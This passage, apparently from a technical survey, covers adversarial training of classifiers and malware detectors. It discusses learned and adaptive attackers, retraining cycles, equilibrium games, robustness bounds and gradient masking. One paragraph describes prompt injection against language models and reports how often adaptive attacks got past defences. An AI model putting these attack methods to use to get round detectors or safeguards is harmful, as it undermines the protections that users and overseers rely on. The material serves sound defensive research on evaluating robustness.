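Fresh PGD with a limit of 0.3 standard deviations per field had an attack success rate of 2.37% against this classifier, compared with 14.33% against one with no adversarial training. The training attack had moved each field by at most 0.1, so the classifier resisted larger changes than it had trained on. The baseline had no defence, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from recomputing the examples.

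### A generator that starts again each round

FGSM, PGD and MalGAN all alter an existing input. The attacker in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) instead creates a new one. It is a network that turns random numbers and a requested digit into a picture of that digit. The picture does not have to be close to any real one. It counts as adversarial if people read it as the requested digit and the classifier does not.

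Each round of their retraining experiment had three stages:

1. Reset the generator to its original state and tune it for 5,000 steps to fool the current classifier.
2. Generate 80,000 images and add them to a pool that holds the images from all earlier rounds.
3. Train the classifier on the pool until it labels nearly all of it correctly.

In the first few rounds, the tuned generator fooled the classifier with over 80% of its images. After thirty rounds, with more than two million images in the pool, tuning the generator could still fool the classifier. The classifier probably hadn't forgotten earlier examples, because it kept training on all of them. Dunn and colleagues think that each time the generator was tuned, it produced kinds of images that the classifier had not yet been trained on.

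The main doubt is whether the generated images still match their labels. To keep the digits recognisable, the tuning program spent about 60% of its steps only on making them realistic. In separate attacks on other classifiers, human judges confirmed that most of the generator's images still showed the requested digit. The judges did not rate images from the retraining rounds, so some of the attacks counted as successes in those rounds may be badly drawn digits.

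Dunn and colleagues also retrained the same classifier against an earlier attack by Song and colleagues, which keeps its generator fixed and searches for random numbers that the generator turns into a misleading image. Only 300 training steps defeated it. The attack ran a new search against the current classifier at every step, but it could find only images that its one generator can make. The comparison suggests that the range of images an attacker can produce matters, as well as how often it updates. It doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the classifier saw new examples at every step in one experiment and once a round in the other.

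### Can an attacker run out of examples?

Dunn and colleagues argue that a generator with no limit on its changes is unlikely to run out of new ones. Recognisable digits can differ in slant, thickness, ornament and countless other ways, and learning to handle one variation may not help a classifier with the next. The number of possible images does not explain this, because a limit of 0.2 per pixel also permits a vast number. But those images all lie close to the original, and a classifier that resists one of them will often resist its neighbours. The unlimited attacker would run out only if the classifier agreed with people about every recognisable digit, which is possible in principle but did not happen in 30 rounds.

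A finite capability set can also allow an attacker to produce a very large number of versions. If a program already has 40 of MalGAN's 160 entries, the attacker can add any combination of the other 120, which gives 2¹²⁰ versions, or about 10³⁶. No detector can train on more than a tiny fraction of these, so it has to generalise from those in its training set.

In *REPLICANT*, attack policies choose from about 3,100 ready-made edits to Android apps and make at most 100 edits per app. When each round's new policy had the same amount of training, the number of new adversarial examples fell from 15,776 in round 1 to 82 in round 15. A second version of the experiment doubled the policy's training every five rounds. In round 11 it found 3,444 new examples, compared with 88 in the first version. Much of the drop therefore came from policies that had not trained for long enough, although even the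 second version found only 221 in round 15. Under some conditions, rounds like these must eventually end, but a falling count does not show that they have.

### Testing on the old attacker or a fresh one

Testing a defence by running the old attacker on new inputs is useful because some real attackers will keep using old tools. But this test greatly overstates the defence's robustness, so testing with a fresh attacker is more informative.

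Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened a detector over 15 rounds. Its accuracy on held-out examples from the latest attack policy stayed near 100% throughout, while the success rate of newly trained policies fell only gradually. The researchers concluded that high accuracy on held-out examples is weak evidence of robustness, because those examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

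*REPLICANT* reports that, at the end of hardening, old policies succeeded 0.1% of the time and fresh ones 9.9%. The first figure is an average over time and the second is not, so their ratio is only approximate. But 9.9% is low, so testing with a fresh attacker can also confirm that a defence works.

Testing against the old attacker can even favour the weaker defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. On one model, the defence that did better against fixed attacks let through 57.4% of attacks from an attacker trained against it, while the other let through 37.0%. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that did best against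 fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive attacks.

Testing with a fresh attacker gives only a lower bound on the damage attackers can do, and a poor search can miss changes that the evaluator has already stored. In Hamm and Mehra's experiment with a limit of 0.4, the recomputed attack caused 3.1% error after 80 rounds, while the stored images from the first attack caused 68.8%. Those images were within the same limit, so a better search could have found them. Evaluators should train the fresh attacker from scratch for long enough, run the stored attacks as well, and report whichever does the most damage.

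## When does repeated retraining lead to a robust classifier?

In the two-route example, a developer could address route B by retraining the detector a second time, on the new attack policy's output. This ends the cycle of attacks and retraining only if the detector can resist both routes at once.

### A detector that can guard only one route

Suppose it can't, perhaps because a detector strict enough to catch both disguises would also block too many harmless files. The developer has to choose which route to guard, and the attacker has to choose which to use. The attacker then succeeds at these rates:

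| | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector guards A | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Detector guards B | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Each side now makes its best response to the other side's latest move. While the detector guards A, a fresh attacker uses B and succeeds 70% of the time. The developer retrains to guard B, so the next attacker returns to A and succeeds 90% of the time. The next retraining restores the first detector, and the cycle repeats. Every retraining cuts the old attacker's success rate to 5%, but fresh attackers average 80% over the cycle. The developer would do better to guard A permanently and accept a 70% success rate for attackers.

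Randomising can do better still. If the detector guards A with probability *q*, drawn anew for each file, the success rates are

$$\text{route A: } 0.05q + 0.9(1-q) = 0.9 - 0.85q$$
$$\text{route B: } 0.7q + 0.05(1-q) = 0.05 + 0.65q$$

The attacker will use whichever route has the higher success rate, so the developer does best by making the two rates equal. This gives *q* = 0.85/1.5, or about 0.567, and a success rate of about 0.418 on either route. If the attacker uses A with probability 0.433, the developer cannot lower the rate further. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist more generally when both classifier and attacker may randomise.

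The attacker's success rate is 0.418 if it gets one attempt per file and cannot see which route the detector is guarding. With two independent attempts, the attacker gets through about 66% of the time. An attacker who can see which route is guarded before choosing its own succeeds about 79% of the time, so against that attacker randomising is worse than always guarding A.

In larger games, developers can search for a good mixture with the double-oracle method, which *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) applies to network defence. The method keeps every past attacker and defender and repeatedly adds each side's best response to the other side's current mixture. It converges to a Nash equilibrium if the best responses are exact, but a trained policy only approximates a best response.

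The cycle ends without randomising if the detector can guard both routes and the developer keeps the old examples. After the first retraining, the detector guards A, so the next attacker uses B. The second retraining uses examples of both, and neither route then succeeds more than 5% of the time. If the developer discards the old examples, the cycle may continue. For example, Hamm and Mehra's second FGSM retraining undid the first.

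### What keeping every example guarantees

Li and colleagues proved a result about retraining that keeps every example. Write *O*(θ, *x*) for the attacker's altered version of a malicious example *x* when the classifier has parameters θ. The developer would like to minimise the adversarial risk on the training data:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{\text{harmless}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_{\text{malicious}} L(\theta, O(\theta, x_i), y_i) + \alpha\|\theta\|_p^p$$

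The last term penalises large parameters. Minimising *R* directly is hard because the attacks change whenever θ does. The algorithm instead attacks and retrains repeatedly until every attack it finds is already in the stored pool.

At that point, the training data already contain every attack on the final classifier. The final training loss therefore includes every term of *R*, plus the losses on the other stored examples. Those losses cannot be negative, so the classifier's adversarial risk is at most its training loss. Li and colleagues' proposition concerns the lowest risk that any θ could achieve, but their proof includes this inequality for the trained classifier, which is more useful to a developer.

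The bound can be loose. If the pool holds a malicious file and ten altered versions, each with a loss of 0.1, they add 1.1 to the training loss, although only one of them counts towards the risk.

The algorithm can also stop without producing a robust classifier. For example, a detector may be able to guard only one of two attack routes, A and B. The pool soon holds examples of both. The detector guards A because that leaves fewer mistakes, and the attacker responds with route B examples that are already in the pool. The algorithm finds nothing new and stops, even though the attacker still succeeds 70% of the time. The bound still holds because the detector's mistakes on route B keep the training loss high. A developer therefore needs to check the final training loss as well as whether the algorithm has stopped.

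The proof assumes that the algorithm runs until it stops by itself, with no limit on rounds, and that the developer never removes or reweights stored examples. It also assumes that the attack always returns a single, optimal result. Even under these assumptions, the bound covers only the training data.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, retraining stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. On a collection of emails with 30 features, it did nearly as well as a method that minimises adversarial risk directly. Retraining also worked with 2,000 features, while the direct method could not handle many more than 30.

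### When the attack misses something

If the attack used in training is only approximate, a real attacker may find a better one, and the bound no longer applies. Li and colleagues partly repair it for a search that changes one feature at a time and restarts from several random points. Suppose there are *B* malicious examples and the search misses the best attack on each with probability *m*. With probability at least 1 − *p*, the bound holds after adding

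$$\delta = Bm + \frac{\sqrt{\ln^2 p - 8Bm\ln p} - \ln p}{2}$$

Here the risk is the number of misclassified examples. With 1,000 malicious examples and *p* = 0.05, a 1% miss rate raises the bound by about 19 examples, and a 10% miss rate raises it by about 126.

This repair does not extend easily to a learned policy, because nobody knows how often such a policy misses the best attack. The calculation also treats misses on different examples as independent, but a policy that has never learned route B will miss it on every file.

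### A linear classifier that never settles

Retraining only on the latest attacks can fail to converge even when a robust classifier exists. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved this for a linear classifier with two classes in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. Feature *i* averages μᵢ in the positive class and −μᵢ in the negative class, and the features are independent once the label is known. The attacker can shift each feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| is no larger than ε, since the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average.

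Suppose a feature has an average of μ = 0.01 in the positive class, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε = 0.02. A classifier trained on clean data gives the feature a positive weight, so the attacker shifts it down by 0.02 in the positive class, to an average of −0.01. After retraining on these examples, the weight is negative. The attacker then shifts the feature up, to an average of 0.03, and the next retraining makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on a non-robust feature never has the same sign two rounds in a row. If there are enough such features, and the training penalises large weights strongly enough, the classifier never converges.

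Yet the game has an equilibrium in which the classifier ignores the non-robust features. In this equilibrium, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to make its average zero. The feature then carries no signal, so using it doesn't help the classifier.

In a linear model, the developer can find this classifier by putting the formula for the worst attack directly into the training loss:

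$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

Here *w* is the vector of weights and ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. On average, each unit of weight on a non-robust feature gains at most |μᵢ| and loses ε, so the best weight is zero.

Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that matched the correct label 70% of the time. Alternating attacks and retraining produced 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% robust accuracy. The direct method produced 70% on both. Robustness lowered clean accuracy by 30 points because the non-robust features were useful without an attack.

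They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and varied how many gradient steps the classifier took between attacks. With one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy, as expected, since by Danskin's theorem both then follow the same gradient. With a second step, the robust accuracy of alternating training fell by 10%, and with a third by almost 20%. Fitting the classifier more fully to each set of attacks made it less robust, which favours updating the attacker at every step over updating it once a round.

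It is uncertain how far this applies to neural networks. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) points out that equilibrium results of this kind rely on toy models. However, it argues that a similar reliance on non-robust features causes robust overfitting, in which a network loses robustness on new data late in adversarial training.

These results do not conflict with Li and colleagues' bound, because Balcan and colleagues' procedure discards old attacks. A pool that keeps them could approximate the equilibrium. In the example above, a pool with three times as much of the attack that makes the average −0.01 as of the one that makes it 0.03 would give an average of zero.

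### What a failed attack policy proves

Theorem 4.1 in Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' AutoRobust paper puts their definition of robustness, which rests on the best possible policy, in terms of reinforcement learning. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for evading the detector within a set number of edits and 0 otherwise. The detector is robust with probability *p* exactly when the optimal policy π\* has an expected reward *R* of 1 − *p*:

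$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] = 1 - p$$

The proof is short because the average of a reward that is always 0 or 1 is the probability of getting 1. The theorem lets us use reinforcement learning to try to determine whether a detector is robust, as long as every edit preserves what the program does. It does not show that any particular detector is robust.

A trained policy succeeds at most as often as the optimal one, so its success rate gives only an upper limit on *p*. If it evades the detector on 10% of files, *p* is at most 0.9, and if it never succeeds, the limit is 1, which adds no information. Testing on more files doesn't help, since after 300 failures in a row an evaluator can be 95% confident that this policy succeeds less than about 1% of the time, but a better policy might still succeed on most files. In the guarding game, a policy that uses only route A succeeds 5% of the time against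 a detector that guards A, which gives an upper limit of 0.95, although the true value of *p* is 0.3.

Even a new policy trained from scratch may stop improving while its strategy is still poor, so the near-zero success rates of new policies in AutoRobust's experiments are evidence of robustness but do not guarantee it.

Each value of *p* also applies to only one set of attacker capabilities and one limit on edits. AutoRobust's policies could add entries to a report of a program's behaviour and replace most kinds of entry, but could not delete any. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also excluded changes to the malware's source code. Even a *p* of 1 would therefore not apply to an attacker who has the source code and can remove the behaviour that identifies the program as malware.

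### Learning without knowing what the attacker can do

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, asked what a developer can guarantee without knowing the capability set. Their results depend on the Littlestone dimension of a family of classifiers, which is defined for a learner that labels one example at a time and sees the right answer after each. The dimension is the number of mistakes the best such learner makes in the worst case, if some classifier in the family gets every example right. For a spam filter that chooses among 1,024 cut-offs on a single score, it is 10, because the learner can halve the number of remaining cut-offs with each mistake.

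Montasser and colleagues first assumed that the developer has a perfect attack oracle, a procedure that finds a successful attack whenever one exists. Their simplest algorithm runs the oracle on each training example and updates the classifier after every successful attack. It stops after a full pass through the training set with no successful attack. This is close to Li and colleagues' method, but the guarantee extends to new inputs. The number of training examples needed grows in proportion to the Littlestone dimension, so the dimension must be finite. The guarantee also assumes that some classifier in the family resists every attack, so it does not cover the detector that can guard only one route. Perfect attacks are also generally intractable to compute, and PGD does not qualify because it can miss attacks that exist.

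If the developer instead updates the classifier in use after each successful attack, the total number of successes can't exceed the Littlestone dimension. An attacker could beat the filter with 1,024 cut-offs at most 10 times, even by repeatedly changing methods. But the developer has to notice each success and learn the correct label and, as before, some classifier in the family must resist every attack. The limit may also be too high to be useful for large models. For a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters, counting the possible networks gives a limit of 32 million successful attacks.

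Developers usually have only an imperfect attack and want to finish training before release. In that case, Montasser and colleagues' method keeps updating the classifier until one version withstands enough attacks in a row. A classifier that the attacker fools more than 1% of the time has less than a 1% chance of withstanding 459 independent attempts, although the full calculation must also allow for trying several versions. The guarantee covers only the attacker used in training, which can respond to the current classifier but must not learn over time. PGD meets this condition. A fixed procedure for training a new policy from scratch would also meet it, but developers would have to run the whole procedure after every update. Montasser and colleagues leave open the question of when robustness carries over to a different attacker.

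Partial knowledge of the capability set helps. Lechner, Pathak and Urner, in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, assume that the true set belongs to a known family. In the simplest case, the sets can be ordered from weakest to strongest, such as increasing limits on the same kind of change. If some classifier resists the true set perfectly, the developer can learn from ordinary examples alone, by training for the largest limit at which a classifier still makes no mistakes on the sample. This works for every family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is a much weaker requirement than a finite Littlestone dimension. For example, the family of classifiers that apply a cut-off at any real number has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone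 dimension. If no classifier is perfectly robust, the developer again needs a perfect attack oracle.

### From a smaller capability set to a larger one

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, studied a developer who trains against a capability set *S* and then faces a strictly larger set *T*. They split the classifier into a feature extractor *h* and a final layer, and defined the variation of *h* as the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of the same input:

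$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\max_{u,\,v\,\in\,N(x)}\;\lVert h(u)-h(v)\rVert\,\Big]$$

*N*(*x*) contains every version of *x* that the attacker can produce. If the loss changes by at most ρ per unit change in the classifier's output, and the output changes by at most σ per unit change in the features, then moving from *S* to *T* raises the worst-case loss by at most ρσ*V*(*h*, *T*).

The developer cannot measure *V*(*h*, *T*) without knowing *T*. Dai and colleagues therefore assume there is an expansion function *s* that approaches zero as its input does and satisfies *V*(*h*, *T*) ≤ *s*(*V*(*h*, *S*)) for every feature extractor in the family. Reducing variation on *S* then tightens the bound for *T*.

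Such a function does not always exist. For example, if the training attacker can only add entries to a file, a feature that records an entry every malicious file already has will show zero variation during training, but an attacker who can delete entries can change it. For linear features, Dai and colleagues proved that a suitable function exists when *S* limits the overall size of a change and *T* also allows changes within another such limit, provided that *h* does not stretch some directions much more than others. Doubling a single limit, for instance, doubles the variation.

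It is unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks, and Dai and colleagues warn that their bounds can be quite loose. In an experiment on CIFAR10, they added a penalty on variation to PGD training. The training attack could change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. At test time, attackers could also make larger pixel changes, warp the image or alter its colours. With the penalty, accuracy against whichever attack worked best on each image rose from 2.48% to 12.59%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.83% to 72.91%. Accuracy against the training attack rose only from 47.47% to 48.84%, so most of the improvement would not have been visible in a test on that attack alone.

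## On images, does gradient-based training stop attacks it never generated?

An image classifier trained against PGD usually resists other attacks within the same pixel limit nearly as well as it resists PGD. Training on one-step FGSM examples protects much less, and neither kind of training reliably protects against changes outside the limit.

### The claim that PGD stands for every gradient attack

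Mądry and colleagues argued that a network that resists PGD should resist every first-order attack, meaning any attack that learns about the network only through its loss and the gradient of that loss. Because PGD reaches nearly the same loss from almost any starting point, they expected other ways of following gradients to do little better. For any first-order attack *A* that stays within the permitted set *S*, the claim is roughly

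$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, A(x), y)\big] \;\lesssim\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, \mathrm{PGD}(x), y)\big]$$

Training that makes the right side small would then make the left side small too, even for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues compared this with cryptography, where a code only has to withstand attackers with realistic computing time. They considered first-order attacks a realistic limit on what an attacker can do, because nearly all large optimisation problems in machine learning are solved with gradients.

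The claim is a conjecture that doesn't cover changes outside *S* or rare high-loss images that gradient steps never reach. Even if it holds, any of the attacks could still succeed, because it only compares them with one another. Mądry and colleagues offer a guarantee against "any adversary" in one version of the paper's abstract, but the conference version's "a well-defined class of adversaries" fits the argument better.

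### How PGD-trained networks did against other attacks

Mądry and colleagues tested the claim on MNIST digits and CIFAR10 photographs. The table gives the accuracy of their PGD-trained networks.

| Attack | MNIST, limit 0.3 | CIFAR10, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Longer PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD following the Carlini-Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
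| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Longer PGD runs lowered accuracy more than any other attack on both datasets, as we would expect if the claim is true. These runs took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR10.

However, every attack in the table moves pixels along the sign of a gradient. The Carlini-Wagner row uses a different loss, from an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, but it still searches with PGD. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018) cites evidence that these networks also resist DeepFool and JSMA, two gradient attacks that search in other ways.

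A harder test is AutoAttack, a set of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack that tries random changes without using gradients. Jia, Zhang and colleagues, in *LAS-AT*, ran it on a large PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy was 54.9% under 50-step PGD and only about three points lower, 51.7%, under AutoAttack, although none of its four attacks was used in training.

GAIRAT, a variant of PGD training that gives some images more weight, is a counterexample from the same tests. It did better than ordinary PGD training under 50-step PGD, with 58.7% accuracy, but much worse under AutoAttack, with 40.3%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which also relies on gradients, reduced its accuracy to 45.6%. Resistance to PGD therefore does not guarantee resistance to every first-order attack, and how well it carries over depends on how the developer trained the network. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision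 in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack, but a comparison based on PGD alone would have ranked these two defences in the wrong order.

### An attack network that one-step training missed

Hamm and Mehra tested their gradient-hardened classifier, which uses the sensitivity penalty, against their learned attack network. They also hardened a second classifier against the attack network and tested it with FGSM. The table shows error rates, with each attack recomputed or retrained for the classifier it targets.

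| Classifier | MNIST: FGSM | MNIST: attack network | CIFAR-10: FGSM | CIFAR-10: attack network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.3% | 99.9% | 76.6% | 50.4% |
| Hardened against FGSM | 2.7% | 95.6% | 48.1% | 34.3% |
| Hardened against the attack network | 10.9% | 1.0% | 73.1% | 23.9% |

The limit is 0.2 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from −1 to 1.

On MNIST, FGSM training gave almost no protection against the attack network, while training against the attack network gave quite good protection against FGSM. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that learned attackers are not always better to train against. The classifier trained against the attack network resisted that network almost perfectly, with an error rate close to the undefended classifier's 22.2% on clean images. But its error rate under FGSM was 73.1%, hardly better than with no defence.

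The attackers used to train the two hardened classifiers searched in different ways, and each apparently missed damaging changes that the other found. Neither infrequent updates nor a smaller set of allowed changes can explain why robustness failed to carry over, because both attackers changed throughout training and had the same pixel limit.

These results don't refute the claim about PGD, because the gradient-based defence trained on single-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained on CIFAR10 can learn to resist FGSM and still fail completely against PGD. Hamm and Mehra did not test their attack network against a PGD-trained classifier.

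### Gradient masking

A network can do well against one-step attacks without becoming robust, by making its gradient a poor guide to where the loss is high. This is gradient masking. FGSM training lowers the left side of the following inequality, while the developer needs the right side to be low:

$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by up to 0.3. At the original image, the loss is 0.10 and rises slightly as the pixel gets brighter, so FGSM brightens it by the full 0.3. But the loss peaks at 0.12 after a tiny change and falls to 0.02 by the full 0.3, so training on the resulting image has nothing to correct. If the pixel gets darker instead, the loss dips at first and then climbs to 3. An attacker who first darkens the pixel by 0.1 gets past the dip and can then follow the gradient to the loss of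 3.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They studied an existing network trained on examples from a one-step attack, which moved each image towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability.

Under a white-box version of this attack, the defended network had an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 69.6% for an undefended network of the same design. Both networks got 22.0% of clean images wrong, so the defence appeared to stop the attack almost completely.

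Three other results showed that it wasn't:

- Examples computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3% error, more than the white-box attack did.
- A small random step before the gradient step raised the error to 64.8%.
- Two gradient steps with no random step caused 58.3% error, so a random first step helped the attacker more than the network's own gradient did.

The gradient was larger on average than in the undefended network, but it pointed in directions that didn't help the attacker. Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem either. On MNIST, a network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way correctly classified over 90% of examples from that attack but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples.

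Evaluators can use the first of the three results as a check. An attacker who can see the network should be able to do at least as much damage as one who can't, so a transfer attack that does more damage than the white-box attack is a warning sign that the white-box attack is too weak. Mądry and colleagues' networks pass this check, since transferred examples did less damage than white-box PGD on both datasets.

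### Learned attackers against PGD-trained networks

Other researchers have run the test missing from Hamm and Mehra's experiments. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which trains two networks together. A generator takes an image and outputs a change to it in one pass. A discriminator learns to tell altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic changes. The generator is also trained to fool the target classifier.

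Mądry's group published a PGD-trained MNIST network as a public challenge. With perturbations limited to 0.3, its accuracy was 93.7% under an ordinary PGD run and 88.9% under AdvGAN, a learned attacker. But the group had already reduced accuracy to 89.3% by running PGD for longer with 20 restarts, so AdvGAN beat a thorough PGD search by only 0.4 points.

The contrast with Hamm and Mehra's 95.6% error is striking, especially since their MNIST limit was much tighter (0.2 on their scale equals 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale used for AdvGAN). The most likely explanation is that PGD training removed weaknesses that one-step training had left in place. But the two attack networks have different designs, so AdvGAN may just be the weaker attacker.

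Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, provide a closer comparison. Their attacker works like PGD, but a small recurrent network chooses each step:

$$\delta_t,\, h_{t+1} = m_\phi(g_t, h_t), \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \delta_t\big)$$

Here *g*ₜ is the current gradient, *h*ₜ is a memory of earlier gradients, and *m* is the learned network with parameters φ. The network handles each pixel separately and has only 120 parameters.

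Against a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the learned attacker reduced accuracy to 41.1% in 10 steps, while PGD reduced it to 42.3%. With 40 steps the learned attacker reduced it to 40.7%, and PGD with 100 steps reduced it to 40.8%. The learned attacker needed fewer steps, but the final accuracy was nearly the same, as the first-order claim predicts.

*Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021), however, reports that a later generator, AI-GAN, had a higher success rate than PGD and AdvGAN in most tests on adversarially trained networks. The AdvGAN comparison shows that the size of such a lead depends heavily on how many steps and restarts the evaluator uses for PGD.

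### Training on examples from other networks

Gradient masking arises because the network in training also determines how strong its training examples are. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this with ensemble adversarial training, in which each batch uses one-step examples from either the current network or one of two or three other networks that stay fixed. The current network cannot weaken the fixed networks' examples by distorting its own gradient.

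They tested the result with five attacks computed on networks that had played no part in training, and reported the worst error. For their larger ImageNet design, the figures were:

| Training | Clean images | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Its own one-step examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

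Robustness carried over to attacks from unfamiliar networks, but not to white-box attacks with several steps. Those attacks did about as much damage as they did to networks trained only on their own one-step examples.

Tramèr and colleagues also derived a bound that helps explain this pattern. For a classifier trained on *N* examples from fixed sources, with probability at least 1 − *p*,

$$\big|\hat R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{new}}\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{disc} + 2\mathcal{R}_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

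The left side is the gap between the average loss on the training attacks and the expected loss on a new attacker. The last two terms shrink as the number of examples grows, but the discrepancy, disc, does not. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two agree on the training attacks' examples and how often they agree on the new attacker's. Transfer attacks from similar networks may have a small discrepancy, but an attack tailored to the finished classifier can have a large one. A developer can't calculate the discrepancy for an attacker nobody has seen.

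The method did well in a 2017 competition in which attackers could not query the defences. Tramèr and colleagues' network came first of 70 entries in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. A high average does not show that a defence stops every attack, though. The winner of the final round also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell as low as 11.8% on some attacks.

Ensemble training sometimes beat PGD training against transferred examples. Xiao and colleagues used an undefended CIFAR-10 network to generate AdvGAN examples, then tested them on defended versions. The attack succeeded 29.5% of the time against the PGD-trained version and 14.3% against the ensemble-trained one. Part of the gap may come from ordinary classification errors, because PGD training tends to lower accuracy on clean images. Training on examples from fixed sources is therefore useful against attackers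 who can't see the network, but PGD training is the better defence against those who can.

### Retraining once on stored images

Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested a simple defence against four attacks. For each attack, they added 50,000 images altered by that attack to CIFAR-10's 50,000 clean training images, retrained the classifier, and ran the same attack on the new version.

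| Attack | Success rate before | Accuracy on altered test images after retraining | Success rate when run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 82% | 91.1% | 13% |
| FGSM | 92.8% | 90.2% | 44.7% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.1% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 90.8% | 99% |

All four retrained classifiers did about equally well on altered images made before retraining, but attacks rerun against them succeeded between 13% and 99% of the time. Thakur and colleagues concluded that retraining stops black-box attacks such as GAP but not white-box attacks, which can use the retrained classifier's gradients.

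GAP may also have failed because it uses a neural network to produce a single pattern and adds that pattern to every image, which gives the classifier far less variety to learn from. The 99% figures are hard to interpret because DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that flips the label, with no fixed limit on its size. They could still succeed almost every time even if retraining had doubled the size of the change they needed. The average size of the successful changes would have been a better measure.

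The study did not test a classifier retrained on one attack against any of the other three. Its results therefore apply to new attackers of the same kind and provide little evidence about unseen methods.

### Learning the attack during training

If PGD is already close to the strongest attack within its limit, training against a better attack should bring only a modest gain. The results mostly fit this. Xiong and Hsieh trained a learned attacker and the classifier together. Compared with PGD training, this raised the lowest accuracy under five attacks from 40.8% to 42.9% on one CIFAR-10 network and from 45.1% to 46.0% on a larger one, but training took about twice as long.

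A learned attacker can also make training worse. An earlier method, L2LDA, generated the changes to images with a convolutional network of about 500,000 parameters. In the same tests on the smaller network, its lowest accuracy was 34.3%, well below that of plain PGD training. Xiong and Hsieh attribute this to the attacker's many parameters, which they say make it hard to train alongside the classifier.

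Jia and colleagues kept PGD but trained a second network to choose its pixel limit, step size and number of steps for each image. These choices have no usable gradient, so they trained the second network with reinforcement learning, like the attack policies for malware. Its reward is higher when one training step on the resulting example leaves the classifier more accurate on clean images and more robust to attack. Early in training, the second network chose a wide range of pixel limits, and later it mostly chose large ones.

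Learning the attack settings raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.8 to 1.9 points when added to three existing forms of gradient-based training. Some of the gain may come from a wider capability set, because the training limits ranged from 3 to 15 while the test used 8. But Jia and colleagues found that a random search over the same settings did less well, so the learning probably helped too.

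### Changes outside the trained limit

All these comparisons keep the attacker within a pixel limit close to the one used in training. Mądry and colleagues also varied the limit, and their MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the 0.3 used in training. Training with a larger limit does not easily fix this. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that PGD training on MNIST failed at every limit tested above 0.3. Some of those failures were inevitable, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square.

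*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) studies how robustness to one kind of change can carry over to another. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept quite good accuracy when the limit applied to the overall size of the change instead of to each pixel. But they tested this only with PGD, so a different search method might have found more changes that fool the network.

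MNIST may also be an unusually easy case. Tramèr and colleagues point out that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are pure black or pure white. A change of 0.3 cannot move such a pixel past the midpoint, so rounding every pixel to black or white removes most of the attack. When they added this rounding step to a network with no adversarial training, a multi-step gradient attack caused at most 11.4% error, similar to the PGD-trained network.

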